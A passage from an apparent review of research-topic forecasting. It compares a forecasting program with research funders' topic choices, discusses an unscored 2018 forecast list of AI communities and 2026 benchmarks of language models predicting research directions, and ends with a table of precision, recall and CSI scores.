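Gracia has also stated how to interpret the results. If the retrospective score was realistic, a list should contain about 14 successes, while random picks from the shortlist would average 4.5. About 14 successes would confirm the score, a smaller improvement over chance would mean it was too optimistic, and no improvement would mean it was an artefact. A single list can distinguish well between the first and last cases. If topics rose independently, 20 random picks would include ten or more successes only about once in 170 tries, but related topics tend to rise together, so luck could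 produce such a result more often.

### The program against eight research funders

Gracia used the same rule to assess how well research funders choose topics. For each year from 2017 to 2022, Gracia took the 20 shortlisted topics named in the most grants from each funder, counting grants from 2010 up to the forecast date. The table shows the outcomes for these topics.

| Chosen by | Succeeded | Shrank |
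|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | 36% | 14% |
| European Commission | 36% | 10% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 35% | 22% |
| Wellcome | 29% | 15% |
| French National Research Agency | 27% | 20% |
| US National Science Foundation | 26% | 17% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 21% | 14% |
| Gates Foundation | 21% | 19% |
| Random picks from the shortlist | 22% | 13% |
| Gracia's program | 71% | 3% |

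The comparison is unfair to the funders in several ways, some of which Gracia acknowledges. Funders try to cure diseases or answer questions, not to predict where papers will multiply. The topics that appear in the most grants are likely to be large, and large topics seldom triple. Every topic came from the program's own shortlist, so a funder got no credit for funding a topic early if the program had overlooked it. Gracia counted a grant only if its text contained the exact name of the topic, although a grant often describes a new subject before it has a settled name.

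The matching also produced a false positive. One topic shared its name with a county, so a grant that mentioned the county counted as support for the topic. Without that match, the success rate for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative falls from 35% to 33%. Most of its successes come from one area, single-cell biology and spatial transcriptomics.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), however, had named 56 of the program's 63 successful topics in a grant before the program first listed them, with a median lead of 58 months. Gracia first estimated this lead at 88 months, which was too high because of another case of leakage. That estimate dated each project by its first year but included text from later renewals, so a project that began in 2010 and took up a new subject in 2020 was counted as funding that subject in 2010.

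NIH funds a very large share of biomedical topics and so reaches most successes early, which means its long lead does not show that it could pick winners. Of the shortlisted topics in its grants, 21% succeeded, compared with 20% of the whole shortlist. The Wellcome data suggest that very early funding may be riskier. Topics that Wellcome had first funded at least five years before the forecast date succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 32% for those first funded within the previous two years. Gracia cautions that this gap is not much larger than chance could produce.

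### Ten forecasts that nobody seems to have scored

In 2020, Klavans and colleagues published a list of the ten AI communities that their method ranked highest in 2018. They wrote that they looked forward to scoring the list once they had data up to 2021. It could be a good prospective test because it names the topics and comes with a fixed rule.

| Community | Papers in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural networks | 4,238 |
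| Word embedding | 1,831 |
| Semantic image segmentation | 1,038 |
| Generative adversarial networks | 964 |
| Image captioning | 615 |
| Intelligent fault diagnosis | 142 |
| Hate speech detection | 105 |
| ReLU networks | 62 |
| Deep computational models | 58 |
| Few-shot learning | 53 |

Gracia searched for a later scoring of the forecasts and found none. The data that Boyack and Klavans released in 2022 do not provide one, because they cover forecasts made from 2016 onward. Georgetown's public tool had a reported precision of about 10%, but that figure is for a different map and a much longer list.

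Anyone with access to Scopus and the original map could still score the forecasts. To meet its forecast, a community at its peak in 2018 had to raise its share of all papers by 26% by 2021. If total output grew by 2% a year, generative adversarial networks would have needed about 1,290 papers in 2021 and few-shot learning about 71. The scorer would have to assign papers published from 2019 to 2021 to the 2018 communities, as Klavans and colleagues did when they extended their earlier map.

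Ten outcomes would be weak evidence of the method's accuracy. Half of its 2014 flags in the same discipline were right, so five successes would match its earlier record. A better test would score all of the method's flags for 2018, not just the top ten from one list.

### Language models as forecasters

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models can anticipate research, but they mostly test predictions of what future papers will contain, not how many there will be.

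Zhou and colleagues started from 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and looked for "weak signals", research directions that were rare between 2019 and 2023 and then grew. They found 66 across 18 of the topics. One was combining large language models with retrieval. They then gave seven AI systems the name of each topic and asked what its early signals had been.

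The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score of 10.1%, which corresponds to a CSI of about 5%. Its first ten answers covered 18.5% of the known signals. Wrong answers were typically too broad, too narrow or about a neighbouring problem. One system covered 7% of the signals with no web search and 18% with eight rounds of searching, but only 10% with unlimited rounds.

These scores may be too low because the reference list is incomplete. Two researchers examined 100 of the answers that matched nothing on the list. One judged 57 to be plausible early signals, and the other 49. But the task was also easier than forecasting. The systems worked from topics already known to have become important, and the training data for some may have included the early signals. Scoring also covered only the 18 topics with known signals, so made-up signals for the other seven did not lower the scores.

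Zhou and colleagues' measure of growth is also open to question. Up to 2023 they counted papers whose abstracts matched a signal, but for 2024 they counted papers that cited any of the signal's early papers, because names change as a subject matures. A paper can cite early work without being about the same subject, so the switch could make a subject appear to grow when it did not.

In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closest to forecasting popularity. They sorted 98,000 AI papers into 202 topics and tried to predict how much each topic's share would change from the year ending in September 2024 to the following year. They tested only simple methods on this task, not language models. The best method used the past citation records of each topic's authors and explained 17% of the variation between topics. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line explained 15%.

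Citation counts for a topic's earlier papers correlated most strongly with the actual changes, at 0.61. But predicting the true average change for every topic would have been more accurate than using these counts to predict the size of each change. An indicator can therefore help rank topics even when it can't be used to estimate how much they will grow.

Ajith and colleagues tested language models differently, asking each to write the title and abstract of a real future paper from its most important references. GPT-5 then scored each result from 1 to 10 for how closely it matched the real paper. It gave its own attempts an average of 5.6, or 5.9 when it could also search the earlier literature, but other judges ranked the models in much the same order. Submitting one of the references unchanged would have scored 4.3, so most of the score comes from knowing the subject. A real forecaster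 would not have these references, because the paper would not exist yet.

Leakage seems to have mattered little in this test. GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, whose training data ran past the start of the test period, scored no higher than GPT-5, and Ajith and colleagues also found no substantial effect in a separate check. This may not hold for forecasts of popularity, because a model that is unlikely to have memorized one abstract among tens of thousands may well have learned which subjects became popular.

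Ajith and colleagues also used their methods to simulate a year of AI papers. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and became more alike as the year went on. A forecaster who relied on such a simulation would probably give too much weight to established topics and miss some new ones.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models propose five research ideas for each of 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly dates, then looked for matching papers over roughly the next four months. Given a summary of recent research, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of cases, and 30% of its ideas matched a paper. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B did much better, with 95% and 55%.

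But Qwen2.5's ideas were also vaguer, and vague ideas are easier to match. Another model, which did not see the later papers, rated how general each idea was. Ideas in the most general group had a match 41% of the time, compared with 21% in the most specific group. Li and colleagues could not work out how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from vagueness. They also did not report how many matches would be expected by chance. One way to estimate this would be to match each set of ideas with papers from a different topic or an earlier period.

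These three studies therefore leave open whether a language model can forecast a topic's popularity. Newer models may score better than those tested. Li and colleagues suggest recording a model's forecasts before the target papers appear, which would remove the doubt about training data.

### The scores side by side

The table lists the main scores. The base rate limits how far a method can beat chance. In Lu and colleagues' study of new MeSH headings, 26% of topics succeeded, so even a perfect list would be only about four times better than chance. Burst detection could reach 25 times chance on PubMed because so few topics succeed there.

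Augur, the method of Salatino and colleagues, has no CSI because its precision counts clusters and its recall counts topics. The figures for Davis and colleagues also call for caution because they rest on only 18 flagged topics. No row shows whether topics stayed popular, and only the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) row shows how a public tool's forecasts turned out.

| Study | Outcome | Base rate | Precision | Recall | CSI | Type of test |
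|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klavans and colleagues, 2012 map | Share grows 8% a year for three years | 3.8% | 35% | 53% | 27% | Retrospective, no later citations in the map |
| Klavans and colleagues, 2018 map | Same | 5.4% | 38% | 57% | 30% | Retrospective, later citations in the map |
| ETO, original model | Same | Below 9% in later data | About 10% | Not reported | At most 10% | Record of a public tool |
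| Khanbayov and Kurban | Papers triple within three years | 13.5% | 27% | 63% | 23% | Retrospective, criteria based on known successes |
| Gracia, burst detection | Papers triple and reach 100 a year | 1.5% | 38% | Not reported | Unknown | Retrospective, original settings |
| Gracia, company program | Same | 22% of shortlist, 1.5% of all topics | 71% | Little more than half of shortlist at most | About 45% at most | Retrospective, developed with outcomes known |
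| Lu and colleagues, first year | Top quarter of new headings by total papers | 26% | 50% | 38% | 27% | Cross-validation with years mixed |
| Lu and colleagues, sixth year | Same | 26% | 48% | 71% | 40% | Same |
| Salatino and colleagues, 1999 | New topic reaches five papers within two years | Not reported | 86% | 76% | None | Retrospective, topic list made later |
| Davis and colleagues, 1994–1997 | Breakthrough or major award | Unknown | 89–94% | Unknown | Unknown | Retrospective, outcomes judged afterwards |
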